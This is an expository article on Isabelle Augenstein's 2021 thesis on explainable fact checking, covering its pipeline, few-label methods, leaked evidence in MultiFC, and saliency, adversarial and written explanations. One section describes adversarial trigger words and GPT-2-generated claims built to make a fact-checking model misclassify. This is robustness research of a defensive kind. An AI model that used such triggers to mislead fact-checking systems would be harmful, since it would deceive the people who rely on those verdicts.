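# Isabelle Augenstein's Thesis "Towards Explainable Fact Checking" (2021)

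## What the thesis is and what it argues

Automatic fact checking uses software to do part of the work of journalists who verify public statements: picking out claims worth checking, gathering relevant texts, and judging whether the claims are true. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (Augenstein, 2021) sets out a research programme for fact-checking software that also explains its verdicts. Isabelle Augenstein, then an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen, works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The thesis brings together ten papers that she and her co-authors published between 2016 and 2020. Hardly anyone in natural language processing worked on automatic fact checking when the first of these papers appeared.

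### A doctorate above the PhD

The work is a *doktordisputats*, the thesis for the Danish degree of *doctor scientiarum* (dr.scient.). The University of Copenhagen's *Guide for future doctors and assessors* describes this as the university's highest academic degree, and its *Dissertation guidelines* for health scientists require a substantially higher level than for a PhD. Augenstein compares it to the French and German Habilitation. Under the Danish *Ministerial Order on Doctoral Degrees* (1996), a candidate may submit several related papers with a "compressed account" of the results, plus signed declarations of what each collaborator contributed. Two official opponents then question the candidate in public, normally for up to an hour and a half each, and other people may register as unofficial opponents.

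Augenstein dated the thesis January 2021 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in August. She defended it on 6 December 2021, in a Copenhagen auditorium and online. The official opponents were Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Lucia Specia of Imperial College London and the University of Sheffield, according to the University of Copenhagen's event notice, *Doctoral dissertation defence by Isabelle Augenstein*. The defence succeeded, according to *Habilitation Abstract* (Augenstein, 2022), a four-page summary she wrote for a German artificial intelligence journal.

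Augenstein argues for the programme in a summary chapter of about thirty pages. The ten papers fill most of the rest, with two on finding claims worth checking, five on stance and three on verdicts. She wrote the summary after the experiments, so the papers are separate studies that were not planned as tests of its argument, and they fit it to varying degrees.

### From a statement to a verdict

Researchers who try to detect false information automatically use one of two approaches. Network-based methods look at who shares a post. Augenstein's example is a study she did with Mareike Hartmann and Yevgeniy Golovchenko of tweets about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which crashed in Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. In their graph, each point is a user, and a line joins two users if one retweeted the other on the subject. Each line is classed as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral.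 The pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian parts of the graph had few connections between them, so a platform could flag the accounts in the part that spread disinformation. But a flagged account may post something true, and the graph provides no evidence to persuade a reader that a particular claim is false.

The thesis studies content-based fact checking methods, which use the text of the claim and the text of the evidence. Augenstein divides fact checking into four steps and illustrates them with the sentence "Immigrants are a drain on the economy."

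The process starts with claim check-worthiness detection, which means deciding whether a statement makes a checkable assertion that deserves verification. The example is a borderline case because it sounds like an opinion, but one can rephrase it as a question about the taxes immigrants pay and the public services they use, which statistics can help answer. Whether it deserves verification is also a matter of judgement. Annotators typically mark only sentences that people are unlikely to believe without verification, and a newsroom interested in politics will choose different claims from one interested in celebrities.

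If the sentence passes, the next stage is evidence retrieval and ranking, in which the system searches for documents that could confirm or refute the claim and orders them by relevance. Designers can limit the search to Wikipedia, extend it to the whole web through a search engine, or, for a rumour on social media, have the system search the replies to the post. For the immigration claim, the search might return a ministry's budget estimate and an economist's study of the labour market.

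The next step is stance detection, which is deciding whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a claim or target. It closely resembles natural language inference, which is deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Augenstein treats both as the same kind of problem, where a model assigns one label to a pair of texts. This gets harder when the two texts share fewer words. A table of "net fiscal contributions of foreign-born residents" may be the best evidence on the immigration claim without containing any of its main words.

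The last step, veracity prediction, assigns a claim a truth label based on the evidence supplied. The system combines the documents' stances with their ranking. Some label sets range in fine steps from completely true to completely false, and some include verdicts such as "not enough information" or "spins the truth".

Retrieval is the only one of these steps without its own chapter. Augenstein explains that only one of the ten papers contributes to it, and only as a side matter. That paper introduced MultiFC, a dataset of claims from fact-checking websites. Some of the other experiments skip retrieval and give the model evidence that people have already found. In *Towards explainable fact checking*, the abstract of a talk given half a year before the thesis, Augenstein (2020) remarked that researchers still had no common understanding of how to frame the subtasks of fact checking.

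### Three axes

Augenstein places each paper on three axes. One is the subtask, meaning the step of the pipeline that the paper addresses.

The thesis also presents three kinds of method for learning from few labels. Models learn a task from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, but fact checking has few such examples, and they follow different labelling schemes. In output space modelling, the model learns a representation of the labels themselves, so that "mostly true" can be closer to "partly true" than to "false". Multi-task learning trains one model on several related tasks together, so that examples for one task help with another. Transfer learning trains the model on tasks in sequence, ending with the target task.

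The remaining axis is the kind of explanation. A system can generate a short text that gives reasons for a verdict. Researchers can also look for a model's weak points by constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make it fail. Or they can compute a post-hoc explanation, which explains a model that has already been trained. This is usually a rationale, meaning the words or sentences of the input marked as grounds for a prediction.

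Nine of the ten papers fall on this scheme's axis of learning from few labels, but only three, all from 2020, fall on the axis of explanation. The subject of the title is thus the newest part of the experimental work and the one with the fewest papers. Augenstein presents the results as first solutions.

The thesis distinguishes interpretability, which concerns what a model as a whole has learned, from explainability, which concerns why it made a certain prediction for a certain input. For example, if every training claim that mentions a particular politician is false, the model may learn to answer "false" whenever the name occurs. An adversarial test that inserts the name into many true claims would reveal this pattern in the model overall. A rationale that highlights the name in one claim explains only that verdict, and the user might take it for an oddity of that case. Augenstein notes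 that other authors often conflate the two terms, partly because an explainable model is often interpretable too.

### The argument and its premises

The case for explainable fact checking begins with the fact that journalists cannot check the hundreds of millions of posts that appear on Twitter every day. There are fewer claims to check than posts, since many posts assert nothing checkable and many others repeat the same claim, but fact-checking organisations can still deal with only the most prominent claims.

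Second, the methods that could handle such volumes are opaque. They rely on deep neural networks, which turn text into layers of numerical features and have too many parameters for anyone to inspect individually. These networks are also growing, which makes them more opaque.

The third premise is that a fact-checking model predicts the veracity of a claim with respect to certain documents, not what Augenstein calls the "irrefutable, objective truth". If counter-evidence exists but the model has no access to it in machine-readable form, the model does not detect that it is missing. Users must therefore examine how the system reached its verdict, and the system has to make that possible.

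Augenstein also starts from the premise that European Union law increasingly requires explanations of automated decisions and transparency from online platforms. Her fifth premise is that labelled data is scarce. Several early datasets had only a couple of thousand training examples, and a neural network trained on so few may not outperform always predicting the most frequent label. When she wrote, no dataset for fact checking as a whole included human rationales.

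Of these premises, scale is a reason to automate fact checking and scarce data is a reason to study learning from few labels, but neither is a reason to explain verdicts. Opacity alone is a weak reason, because people rely on many instruments they cannot inspect, provided that the instruments are reliable. Opacity becomes a serious problem because a verdict is relative to the documents the system has. A fact-checker may work exactly as designed and still be wrong because its documents were incomplete, and users cannot tell from a good average score when this has happened. Legal duties aside, the argument for explanation depends on whether an explanation can reveal such errors.

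### A claim that no document refutes

Gurevych, one of the official opponents, co-wrote a study of this difficulty that appeared within a year of the defence. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the false claim that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. Credible sources would probably have reported this if it had been true. Because it was false, nobody had a reason to publish the opposite, and a search before the first fact-check would have found no page saying that vaccine production spares sharks. The fact-checkers instead traced the claim to the assumption that the vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and rebutted that assumption.

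This situation is common. Glockner and colleagues examined 100 pieces of misinformation from the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that depended on images, scam pages or similar material. In 20 of the remaining 75, about 27%, the fact-checkers had refuted the claim with evidence that directly contradicts it. In 49, they had to identify the claimant's source and show that it did not support the claim or was untrustworthy. The percentage is rough because the sample is small and several strategies sometimes applied to one claim. Even if the true share were twice as high, nearly half of such claims would lack direct counter-evidence.

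A content-based system might receive the shark claim before any fact-check exists and label it "true". A rationale could show that the verdict rests on a page about squalene. A careful user would see that the page covers sharks and squalene but not the vaccine's contents, and would discount the verdict. So far, the third premise holds. But a rationale is part of the input, so it cannot point to a document that the search never returned. The user also cannot learn from it whether the missing evidence does not exist, is inaccessible, or was missed because of a poor search query.

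An explanation can help more with the opposite fault, where the system gives a correct verdict that it has in effect copied. In MultiFC, Glockner and colleagues found that at least 69.7% of 16,244 false claims came with leaked evidence, meaning search results that were taken from a fact-checking article or repeated its conclusion. One such snippet contains the words "The story is a hoax". They trained BERT, a then widely used language model, on the dataset and scored it by macro F1 (F1 combines precision and recall in one score; macro F1 averages it over all labels equally). On PolitiFact claims, it scored 59.7 where the evidence leaked the verdict and 25.6 where they had detected no leak. Macro F1 did not drop in this way on Snopes claims, whose labels are heavily skewed towards "false", but F1 pooled over all claims fell there too, from 68.7 to 57.2. If a rationale highlighted the word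 "hoax", the user could see at once that the system had copied the verdict and would have nothing to copy for a new claim.

The best output for the shark claim is no verdict. A claim can be true or false even when the available evidence cannot settle it, so whether the evidence is sufficient is a separate question from whether the claim is true. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) centres on this distinction. Augenstein took up the question soon after the thesis, as last author of *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022). She and her colleagues deleted phrases or sentences from the evidence for claims in three datasets, keeping the text grammatical, and asked people whether enough remained. For example, one claim dates the discovery of uranium-235 to 2005, and the evidence no longer refutes it once the correct year, 1935, is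 deleted. Three language models trained for fact checking detected the gap in 63% of cases when a date was missing, but in only 21% when an adverbial modifier was missing, such as "heavily" in "heavily revised". Extra training on incomplete evidence raised F1 on this task by up to 17.8 points. In the thesis *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), Atanasova suggested using such models on new false claims that, much like the shark claim, spread before any reputable source can refute them.

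Current systems can also write out their reasoning, but this does not always give the user the explanation Augenstein asked for. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, checked 293 claims with a language model of nine billion parameters, first against small stores of evidence that annotators had selected and then against full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections, so results on hand-picked evidence considerably overstate a system's accuracy. Errors remained even where the evidence was complete. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned the sentence that refutes it, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, yet the model gave "supported" as its verdict.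 An automatic consistency check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A user who saw only this final label would blame the search. A user who also read the reasoning would see that it reached the right answer, but would still need a record of the consistency check to understand why the label was different.

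## How the models choose claims and judge them with few labels

A system can also make errors before it searches for anything, when it decides which sentences to check. A model learns to do this from sentences that people marked as worth checking and sentences they left unmarked. The unmarked ones are hard to interpret because some contain no checkable claim, while others contain claims that an annotator found believable or not quite clear-cut enough to mark.

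### Sentences that nobody marked

Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, studied this problem in three kinds of text. On Wikipedia, the marked sentences were those with a citation. On Twitter, journalists had labelled 5,802 posts about five news events as rumours or non-rumours. In seven political speeches, fact-checking organisations had marked the sentences they thought worth checking.

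Ordinary training treats every unmarked sentence as a negative example, so the model learns to reject some claims that deserve checking. Positive-unlabelled learning treats the label of an unmarked sentence as unknown. Wright and Augenstein built on a version that Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008. This version starts with a classifier f that predicts whether a sentence x is marked. Its output f(x) is usually lower than the probability that x is check-worthy, because annotators miss some check-worthy sentences. The average of f(x) over marked sentences held back from training gives an estimate of c, the probability that a check-worthy sentence is marked.

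The method assumes that the marked sentences are a random sample of all check-worthy ones. Then f(x) equals c times the probability that x is check-worthy, and Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = ((1 − c)/c) · (f(x)/(1 − f(x)))

Here w(x) is the probability that an unmarked sentence x is check-worthy. If annotators miss nothing, c is 1 and every weight is 0. For a lower c, the weight grows with f(x) and reaches 1 when f(x) equals c. A second classifier then trains on each unmarked sentence twice, as a positive example with weight w(x) and as a negative example with weight 1 − w(x).

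Wright and Augenstein added a step they call positive unlabelled conversion, which turns the unmarked sentences with the highest weights into full positives. They estimate the share of positives in the data by adding the weights of the unmarked sentences to the number of marked sentences and dividing by the total number of sentences. They then convert unmarked sentences, starting with the highest weights, until the positives reach that share.

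Suppose there are four marked sentences and six unmarked ones, and c is 0.8, so that (1 − c)/c is 0.25.

| f(x) of the unmarked sentence | w(x) | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | full positive |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | full positive |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% positive, 75% negative |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 11% positive, 89% negative |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 6% positive, 94% negative |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 3% positive, 97% negative |

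The weights add up to about 1.57, so the estimated share of positives is (4 + 1.57)/10, or about 0.56. The marked sentences make up 0.4 of the data. Converting one more sentence raises their share to 0.5, still below 0.56, and converting a second raises it to 0.6, so the procedure stops there. The second converted sentence now counts as a certain positive, although its estimated probability of being check-worthy was only 0.375. The method allows some such mistakes so that it misses fewer claims.

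The gains were small. On Wikipedia, BERT's mean F1 over 15 training runs rose from 81.0 with ordinary training to 81.8 with conversion, which is less than the typical variation between runs. On Twitter rumours, it rose from 65.0 to 67.0 when the model trained with conversion first on Wikipedia and then on tweets. Ordinary training on Wikipedia beforehand had almost no effect (65.1), so the benefit came from treating the unmarked sentences as unknown. Elkan and Noto's simpler method scored 67.2, so the conversion step added nothing measurable. Recall, the share of marked rumours that the models found, rose from about 61% to 66%, while precision, the share of flagged posts that were marked rumours, fell by about two points.

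The method failed on political speeches. Wright and Augenstein scored these models by mean average precision, which is high when the marked sentences come near the top of the model's ranking. BERT scored 33.0 with ordinary training and 34.4 when it first had ordinary training on Wikipedia. Conversion on the speeches lowered the score to 26.7, and Elkan and Noto's method lowered it to 18.8.

To find out why, Wright and Augenstein had two experts relabel the 100 sentences that the conversion models ranked highest in each dataset. The experts judged only whether each sentence makes a checkable assertion about the world. Their labels agreed well with the original ones on Wikipedia (average F1 85.1) and Twitter (84.2), but poorly on the speeches (48.3). The experts accepted nearly all the speech sentences that the organisations had marked, but these made up only about a third of the speech sentences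 they accepted. In one document, a sentence about the lowest unemployment rate in decades was unmarked, while a very similar sentence about new unemployment claims was marked.

Wright and Augenstein suggest that the organisations may be interested only in certain claims, such as those most likely to be false. If so, the marked sentences are not a random sample of the check-worthy ones, and the formula's main assumption fails. The selective labels also distort the test, because a model loses points for ranking an unmarked claim highly even if the claim deserves checking. The method's low scores mean that it predicts these organisations' choices badly, but the claims it picks may still be worth checking.

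### Stance towards new targets and in conversations

Labelled texts are also scarce in stance detection. Researchers used to train a separate model for each target, such as a politician or a policy, so each new target required new labelled texts. *Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding* (Augenstein, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the target part of the model's input. One of the paper's examples is a tweet that calls Donald Trump the only honest voice of the Republican Party. The tweet supports Trump and implicitly opposes Hillary Clinton, whom it does not mention, so a single model needs the target as input to give both answers.

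Their model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text word by word and updates a memory as it goes. It processes the target first and then the tweet, starting from the memory that the target left, so the same tweet produces different features for different targets. It also does this in reverse word order and combines the results. The researchers trained it on tweets about five targets, including Clinton and climate change, and tested it on 707 tweets about Trump. It scored an F1 of 49.0, averaged over the labels "for" and "against". A model without the target scored 39.6, and one that processed target and tweet separately scored 41.7, so most of the gain came from letting the target shape how the model processed the tweet. When the researchers trained the model on Trump tweets with rough labels assigned by a program, F1 rose to 58.0.

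A reply on social media can also be hard to interpret by itself. After a shooting in Ottawa, someone posted a photo that supposedly showed soldiers back on guard at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. One user replied that the photo dated from before the shooting, and another doubted that any soldiers were there. A further reply, which begins "wondered as well", makes sense only to someone who has read the reply expressing doubt.

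*Discourse-Aware Rumour Stance Classification in Social Media Using Sequential Classifiers* (Zubiaga, Kochkina and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such context helps. It compared classifiers that treat each tweet separately with classifiers that follow a chain of replies, using 4,519 tweets labelled as supporting a rumour, denying it, querying it or only commenting. An LSTM that followed the chain reached a macro F1 of 44.9, against 41.5 for a standard single-tweet classifier using the same features (wording, length and punctuation). Another single-tweet classifier reached 43.7 with different features, so the advantage was modest. All these scores are low partly because 64% of the tweets only comment, which leaves few examples of the other three stances.

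Labelled data may also come from different events or years from the texts being classified. In *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) classified rumours about an event absent from the training data. They trained one model on each known event and one on all of them together, and averaging the models' predictions raised F1 from 62.3 to 64.1. *Back to the Future* (Bjerva, Kouw and Augenstein, 2019) deals with changes in language over time. For example, "Bert" was usually a person's name before 2018 and afterwards often meant the language model. The method adjusts the numerical features of older texts to match those of newer ones. According to Augenstein, it needs only two to ten labelled examples per class from the new year and outperformed models trained on more data.

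### Twenty-six websites and 165 verdicts

The thesis's main resource for veracity prediction is MultiFC (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 34,918 claims from 26 English-language fact-checking websites. It includes the journalists' verdicts, details such as the speaker and topic, and, as evidence, the top ten Google results for each claim. For example, FactCheck.org gave the verdict "distorts" to Donald Trump's claim that Mexico and Canada assemble cars from foreign parts and send them to the United States untaxed.

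PolitiFact has no such verdict, but it has "mostly false", which may mean much the same. The sites used 165 different labels, including "misattributed" and "not the whole story", and did not always state in their guidelines how severe a label was. Augenstein and colleagues therefore had the model learn how the labels relate, using label embeddings, instead of converting them to a common scale by hand. *Multi-task Learning of Pairwise Sequence Classification Tasks Over Disparate Label Spaces* (Augenstein, Ruder and Søgaard, 2018) introduced this technique.

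A label embedding is a list of numbers that represents a label. The model turns the claim and its evidence into a list h of the same length. It scores each label by the dot product of h and the label's list, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the lists have only two numbers and h is (2, 1). If "distorts" is (0.9, 0.4) and "mostly false" is (1.0, 0.3), their scores are 2.2 and 2.3, while a label "true" at (−1.0, 0.2) scores −1.8. The model ignores labels that the claim's website does not use and turns the remaining scores into probabilities.

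The numbers in each embedding start out meaningless, and training adjusts them. If claims that FactCheck.org calls "distorts" resemble claims that PolitiFact calls "mostly false", the two labels end up with similar embeddings. This can help sites with little data, such as FactCheck.org, which contributed only 485 claims with 11 labels, too few to learn each label separately. PolitiFact contributed over 15,000.

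Models trained on each site separately reached a macro F1 of 38.8, averaged over the sites. Training one model on all sites together raised the average to 44.8, and adding label embeddings raised it to 49.2, the best result. Every site counts equally in this average, whatever its size. The best model scored 100 on five small sites, where the wording of the claim often revealed the verdict. These sites hold under 2% of the claims, but without them the average falls to about 37. On PolitiFact the model scored 27.6, and on Snopes, which had 12 labels, it scored 9.7.

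Evidence seemed to matter a great deal. Among models that weren't given details about speaker and topic, one that received only the claim scored 25.3, and one that also received the search results scored 44.1. The second model learned to weight some results more than others. A version that weighted all ten results equally scored only 24.8, no better than the model without evidence.

### Verdicts without the claim

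Such gains suggest that the model compares the claim with the evidence. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, who had all helped to create MultiFC, tested this in *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) by leaving out the claim. A model that receives only the evidence should do badly, because nobody can judge a claim without knowing what it is. They trained three kinds of model on the PolitiFact and Snopes claims, with versions of each that received the claim, the evidence or both.

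On PolitiFact, BERT reached a macro F1 of 28.2 with only the claim, 35.9 with only the evidence and 29.2 with both. On Snopes, the three scores were within a point of each other, with the evidence alone again slightly ahead. An LSTM adapted from the original MultiFC model did equally well with and without the claim. Hansen and colleagues give the example of "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". A search might return the same pages for both, and a model that ignores the claim would then have to give both the same verdict.

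They conclude that the models do not learn to reason. The experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that a good score on this data is not evidence of reasoning. A model could still compare the claim with the evidence in some cases and take a shortcut in others.

Models likely take a shortcut by copying the verdict from the leaked evidence that Glockner and colleagues found. Hansen and colleagues had removed search results from the website that checked the claim, but verdicts can still leak because other sites check the same claim or report the outcome. The fact-checking site Snopes was the second most common source of evidence in MultiFC, after Wikipedia. When Glockner and colleagues tested BERT on PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence, it scored just as well without the claim. Where they had detected no leak, leaving out the claim lowered macro F1 by 3.5 points, so the model made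 some use of the claim when it could not copy the verdict.

Deleting the leaks would leave little usable evidence. Glockner and colleagues read the evidence for 100 false claims where their automatic search had found no leak, and found that 32 did have one. Only five of the 100 had refuting evidence and no leak. For 40 claims, the evidence included pages that supported the false claim, and in 35 of these cases the pages were themselves misinformation. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (2024) conjectures that Google checks the claim internally and returns pages that agree with it. A simpler explanation is that pages repeat a false claim, often before anyone has refuted it.

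*Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), a follow-up by other researchers with the same main title as the study by Hansen and colleagues, also concludes that models rely on features of the evidence that are typical of fake news. Some models did worse after the researchers removed such features. Augenstein and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2019, when their model did well on topics where claims tend to get the same verdict.

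Glockner and colleagues still consider datasets like MultiFC valuable. False claims often recur, and when one does, it makes sense to look up the existing fact-check. Scores on MultiFC mislead only when readers take them as a measure of how well a system would judge a new claim.

### Recent language models

Large language models can now judge a claim from written instructions, without training on thousands of labelled verdicts, so the shortage of labels matters less than it did in 2021. Finding evidence is still a weak point, as the test by Pavlíček and colleagues showed.

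Statements that mix truth and falsehood have also long been hard to judge. When Hansen and colleagues grouped PolitiFact's verdicts into false, half-true and true, BERT given only the evidence recognised 65% of the false claims but 33% of the half-true ones. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) reports a similar pattern for fake news written by AI systems. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash detected it noticeably better than older models such as GPT-4o, but mainly where the fabrication was obvious and the central claim entirely false. Articles that mixed true and false content remained hard for every model. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

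## Three kinds of explanation and what they explain

Someone who reads the verdict "false" may want to know why the claim is false or why the system called it false, and the answers can differ. The model that learned to answer "false" to a politician's name could still accompany its verdict with an accurate summary of the evidence against the claim. That summary is a justification, which gives reasons why a verdict is right, whether or not the model used them. An explanation of how the model reached its verdict would have to mention the name. This explanation would not show that the claim is false, but it would give the user reason to doubt the system's next verdict on the same politician.

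An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction, and plausible to the extent that people find it understandable and convincing. The summary in the example is plausible but not faithful. Of the three kinds of explanation in Augenstein's thesis, highlighted words and adversarial examples provide evidence about the model, while written explanations justify its predictions.

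### Highlighted words

Post-hoc methods that highlight words give each input word a saliency score, which estimates how much the word contributed to the prediction. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time and records how much the output changes. Shapley value sampling averages a word's contribution over random combinations of the other words. LIME fits a simple linear model that approximates the network near the given input, and takes the scores from that linear model. Gradient-based methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word.

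These methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) introduces five tests for choosing among them.

Agreement with human rationales measures how closely the scores match the words that people marked as grounds for the right answer. This tests plausibility, but the researchers note that high agreement does not necessarily mean the scores explain the model's prediction. Confidence indication measures how well the scores predict the model's confidence. If a model labels a review "positive" with high confidence, some words should score high for "positive" and low for "negative", but if its confidence is low, no word should stand out.

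Two tests concern consistency. Consistency across models compares networks of the same design that started from different random numbers. The more similar the activity inside two networks when they process a text, the more similar the scores a good method should give the words. Consistency across instances makes the same comparison between pairs of texts in a single network.

The faithfulness test checks whether the words a saliency method ranks highest are the ones the model relied on. For all the test texts, the researchers mask the top 10% of words, then the top 20%, and so on until every word is gone, running the model and recording its F1 at each step. If the ranking is faithful, the words the model relied on disappear early and F1 drops early. For example, one of the study's datasets contains the contradictory sentences "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking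 away, empty-handed". If a method ranks "adult" and "black" highest while the model relies on "stick" and "empty-handed", the model will keep giving the right answer for longer.

The researchers compared methods by the area under the resulting curve, where smaller is better. Suppose there are three measurements instead of the study's eleven, and F1 starts at 90 and ends at 20. If F1 is 40 when half the words are gone, the area is 0.5 × (90 + 40)/2 + 0.5 × (40 + 20)/2 = 47.5. If another method's ranking leaves F1 at 80 halfway, the area is 67.5, so that method did worse at finding the words that mattered. The researchers also ran the test with random scores as a baseline.

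Augenstein notes that rationales for fact checking would have to connect parts of the claim with parts of the evidence, and no dataset had them yet. The study therefore used three tasks other than fact checking: natural language inference, which was the closest available, and sentiment analysis of film reviews and of tweets. For each task, the researchers trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, making nine settings in total.

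They rescaled the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. A gradient-based method came first in seven settings and LIME in the other two. In one of those two, BERT on natural language inference, LIME scored 0.81, the best gradient-based method 0.80 and random highlighting 0.20. Gradient-based methods also did best on the faithfulness test alone. LIME, Occlusion and Shapley value sampling were better at indicating the model's confidence, as expected of methods that compare its outputs on altered inputs.

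The good result for gradients depends on how researchers combine the numbers in a word's gradient into a single score. The gradient has one number for each of the hundreds of features that represent the word. Averaging can cancel these numbers out, since 3 and −3 average to 0, whereas the square root of the sum of their squares is about 4.2. With BERT on tweets, one gradient-based method scored 0.75 using the square root and 0.31 using the average. On film reviews, the averaged version scored 0.43, below random highlighting at 0.52.

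The overall ranking also mixes faithfulness with plausibility, because it weights agreement with human annotations as heavily as the masking test. Seven of the nine ways of computing highlights were most faithful on the convolutional network, but highlights for BERT agreed better with the words people had marked. A user who judges highlights by whether they look sensible would therefore tend to trust less faithful ones.

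### Claims that mislead the model

Finding inputs that make a model fail can also show what it relies on. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) did this in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* with a model trained on FEVER, a large dataset of claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The model takes a claim with evidence and outputs "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". The researchers searched automatically for trigger words, single words that change the model's output when added to many different claims. If a word has this effect without changing what the claims mean, the model has probably learned a spurious cue, like the politician's name.

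The first search was flawed because it allowed triggers that changed a claim's meaning. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negations, which can turn a true claim into a false one, so "refutes" may be the correct answer. For example, placing "nothing" before claims that the evidence supports reduced F1 on them from 93.8 to 1.7. The researchers repeated the search with an added preference for words that preserve the claim's meaning. Nearly all the negations disappeared, and the triggers became weaker. F1 over all claims was 86.6 without triggers, 60.2 on average with the first set and 76.3 with the second.

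A word added to the start of a sentence is also easy to spot, so the researchers had the language model GPT-2 write new claims that contain a trigger. The fact-checking model's F1 was 53.4 on the 156 claims written with the first set of triggers and 63.5 on the 156 written with the second. It misclassified the claim "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", which came with evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean.

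The paper and the thesis both describe the result for the second set as "23.8% worse" than on the original claims, but this doesn't match the scores. A fall from 86.6 to 63.5 is 23.1 points, or 26.7%. The paper's figure for the first set, 38.4%, does match its scores.

Many of the generated claims also lost their intended label. GPT-2 was supposed to write equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable claims, but the labels people gave them matched the intended ones with a macro F1 of only 58.9. This does not by itself explain the fact-checking model's poor scores, because the researchers scored it against the human labels. However, the two annotators often disagreed, and a third person had to settle the disputes. Some claims were barely meaningful, such as "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region." The paper also reports no scores for generated claims without triggers, so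 part of the fall in scores may come from GPT-2's odd sentences. The experiment with single added words isolates the effect of the triggers better, and it found a fall of about ten points once the search favoured words that preserve meaning.

Triggers describe the model as a whole rather than a single verdict, so they are most useful to its developers, who can add such claims to the training data.

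### Written justifications

With highlights, readers must work out for themselves how the words relate to the claim. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained a model to give a short written explanation along with its verdict. They describe their study as the first on generating such explanations.

The researchers used fact-checks from PolitiFact. A journalist's report averages 39 sentences, followed by a summary of about four sentences that justifies the verdict. They removed the summary and trained a model to select four sentences from the rest of the report that are similar to the summary. A program created the training examples by picking the sentences in each report that shared the most two-word sequences with the summary.

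The joint model does two tasks at once. It estimates for each sentence of the report how likely it is to belong in the explanation, and it predicts one of six verdicts, from "true" to "pants on fire". Some of its layers serve both tasks. Training minimises

L = 0.9 · L(explanation) + 0.1 · L(verdict)

where each L on the right measures the errors on one task. The weights bring the two kinds of error to about the same scale, so they do not mean that the explanation counts nine times as much.

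One claim in the data, which PolitiFact rated half-true, is that the last major oil spill from a drilling accident in America happened in 1969. According to the journalist's report, the Santa Barbara spill that year was the largest in volume, at an estimated 100,000 barrels. But two American spills in 1970 also rank among the world's ten largest from marine wells, and scientists told PolitiFact that a spill's volume has little to do with its impact. According to the summary, the 1969 spill was the nation's largest blowout, but it is wrong to call it the last major one.

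A model that only selects sentences can output this conclusion only if it already appears in the report. Otherwise, at best it can select the sentences about 1970 and about the scientists. The program's method for picking training examples does not weigh these two equally. The sentence about smaller but devastating spills shares five two-word sequences with the summary, including "far smaller" and "been devastating". The sentence about the 1970 spills is the strongest evidence against the word "last", but it shares almost none because the summary makes the same point in different words.

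The researchers compared the joint model with two separate models, one that selects sentences and one that predicts verdicts. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences an explanation shares with the journalist's summary.

| | Journalists' summaries | Joint model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 of the verdicts | 44.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| ROUGE-2 | – | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Average rank for coverage (1 is best) | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
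| Average rank for overall quality | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Both readers inferred the correct verdict | 40% | 30% | 24% |

The 44.3 in the first row is the score of a model that received the journalists' summaries instead of the full reports. For the last row, people saw only an explanation and decided whether the claim was true or false.

Joint training improved the verdicts by one point on 1,255 test claims, which is too little to settle whether it helps. ROUGE-2 fell slightly, but people tended to prefer the joint model's explanations. One example is Marco Rubio's claim that more than half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The journalist's summary in the data mostly repeats the claim, so the separate model scored well by selecting sentences that repeat it too. The joint model selected a sentence reporting that 699,924 of the modifications had been cancelled,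 which is slightly more than half. This sentence is far more useful to a reader, although it overlaps less with the summary.

The human ratings are weak evidence, however. Three people ranked explanations for 40 claims, and one of them preferred the separate model's explanations overall. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.67. Even with the journalists' own summaries, both readers reached the correct verdict only 40% of the time.

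A more basic objection is that the model condenses a fact-check a human has already done. The journalist found the evidence, interviewed the scientists and wrote the report with the verdict in mind. Augenstein concedes that this is a "simplified setting". She writes that the explanation would ideally come directly from the model's hidden layers, without training on human examples, but that this is extremely challenging.

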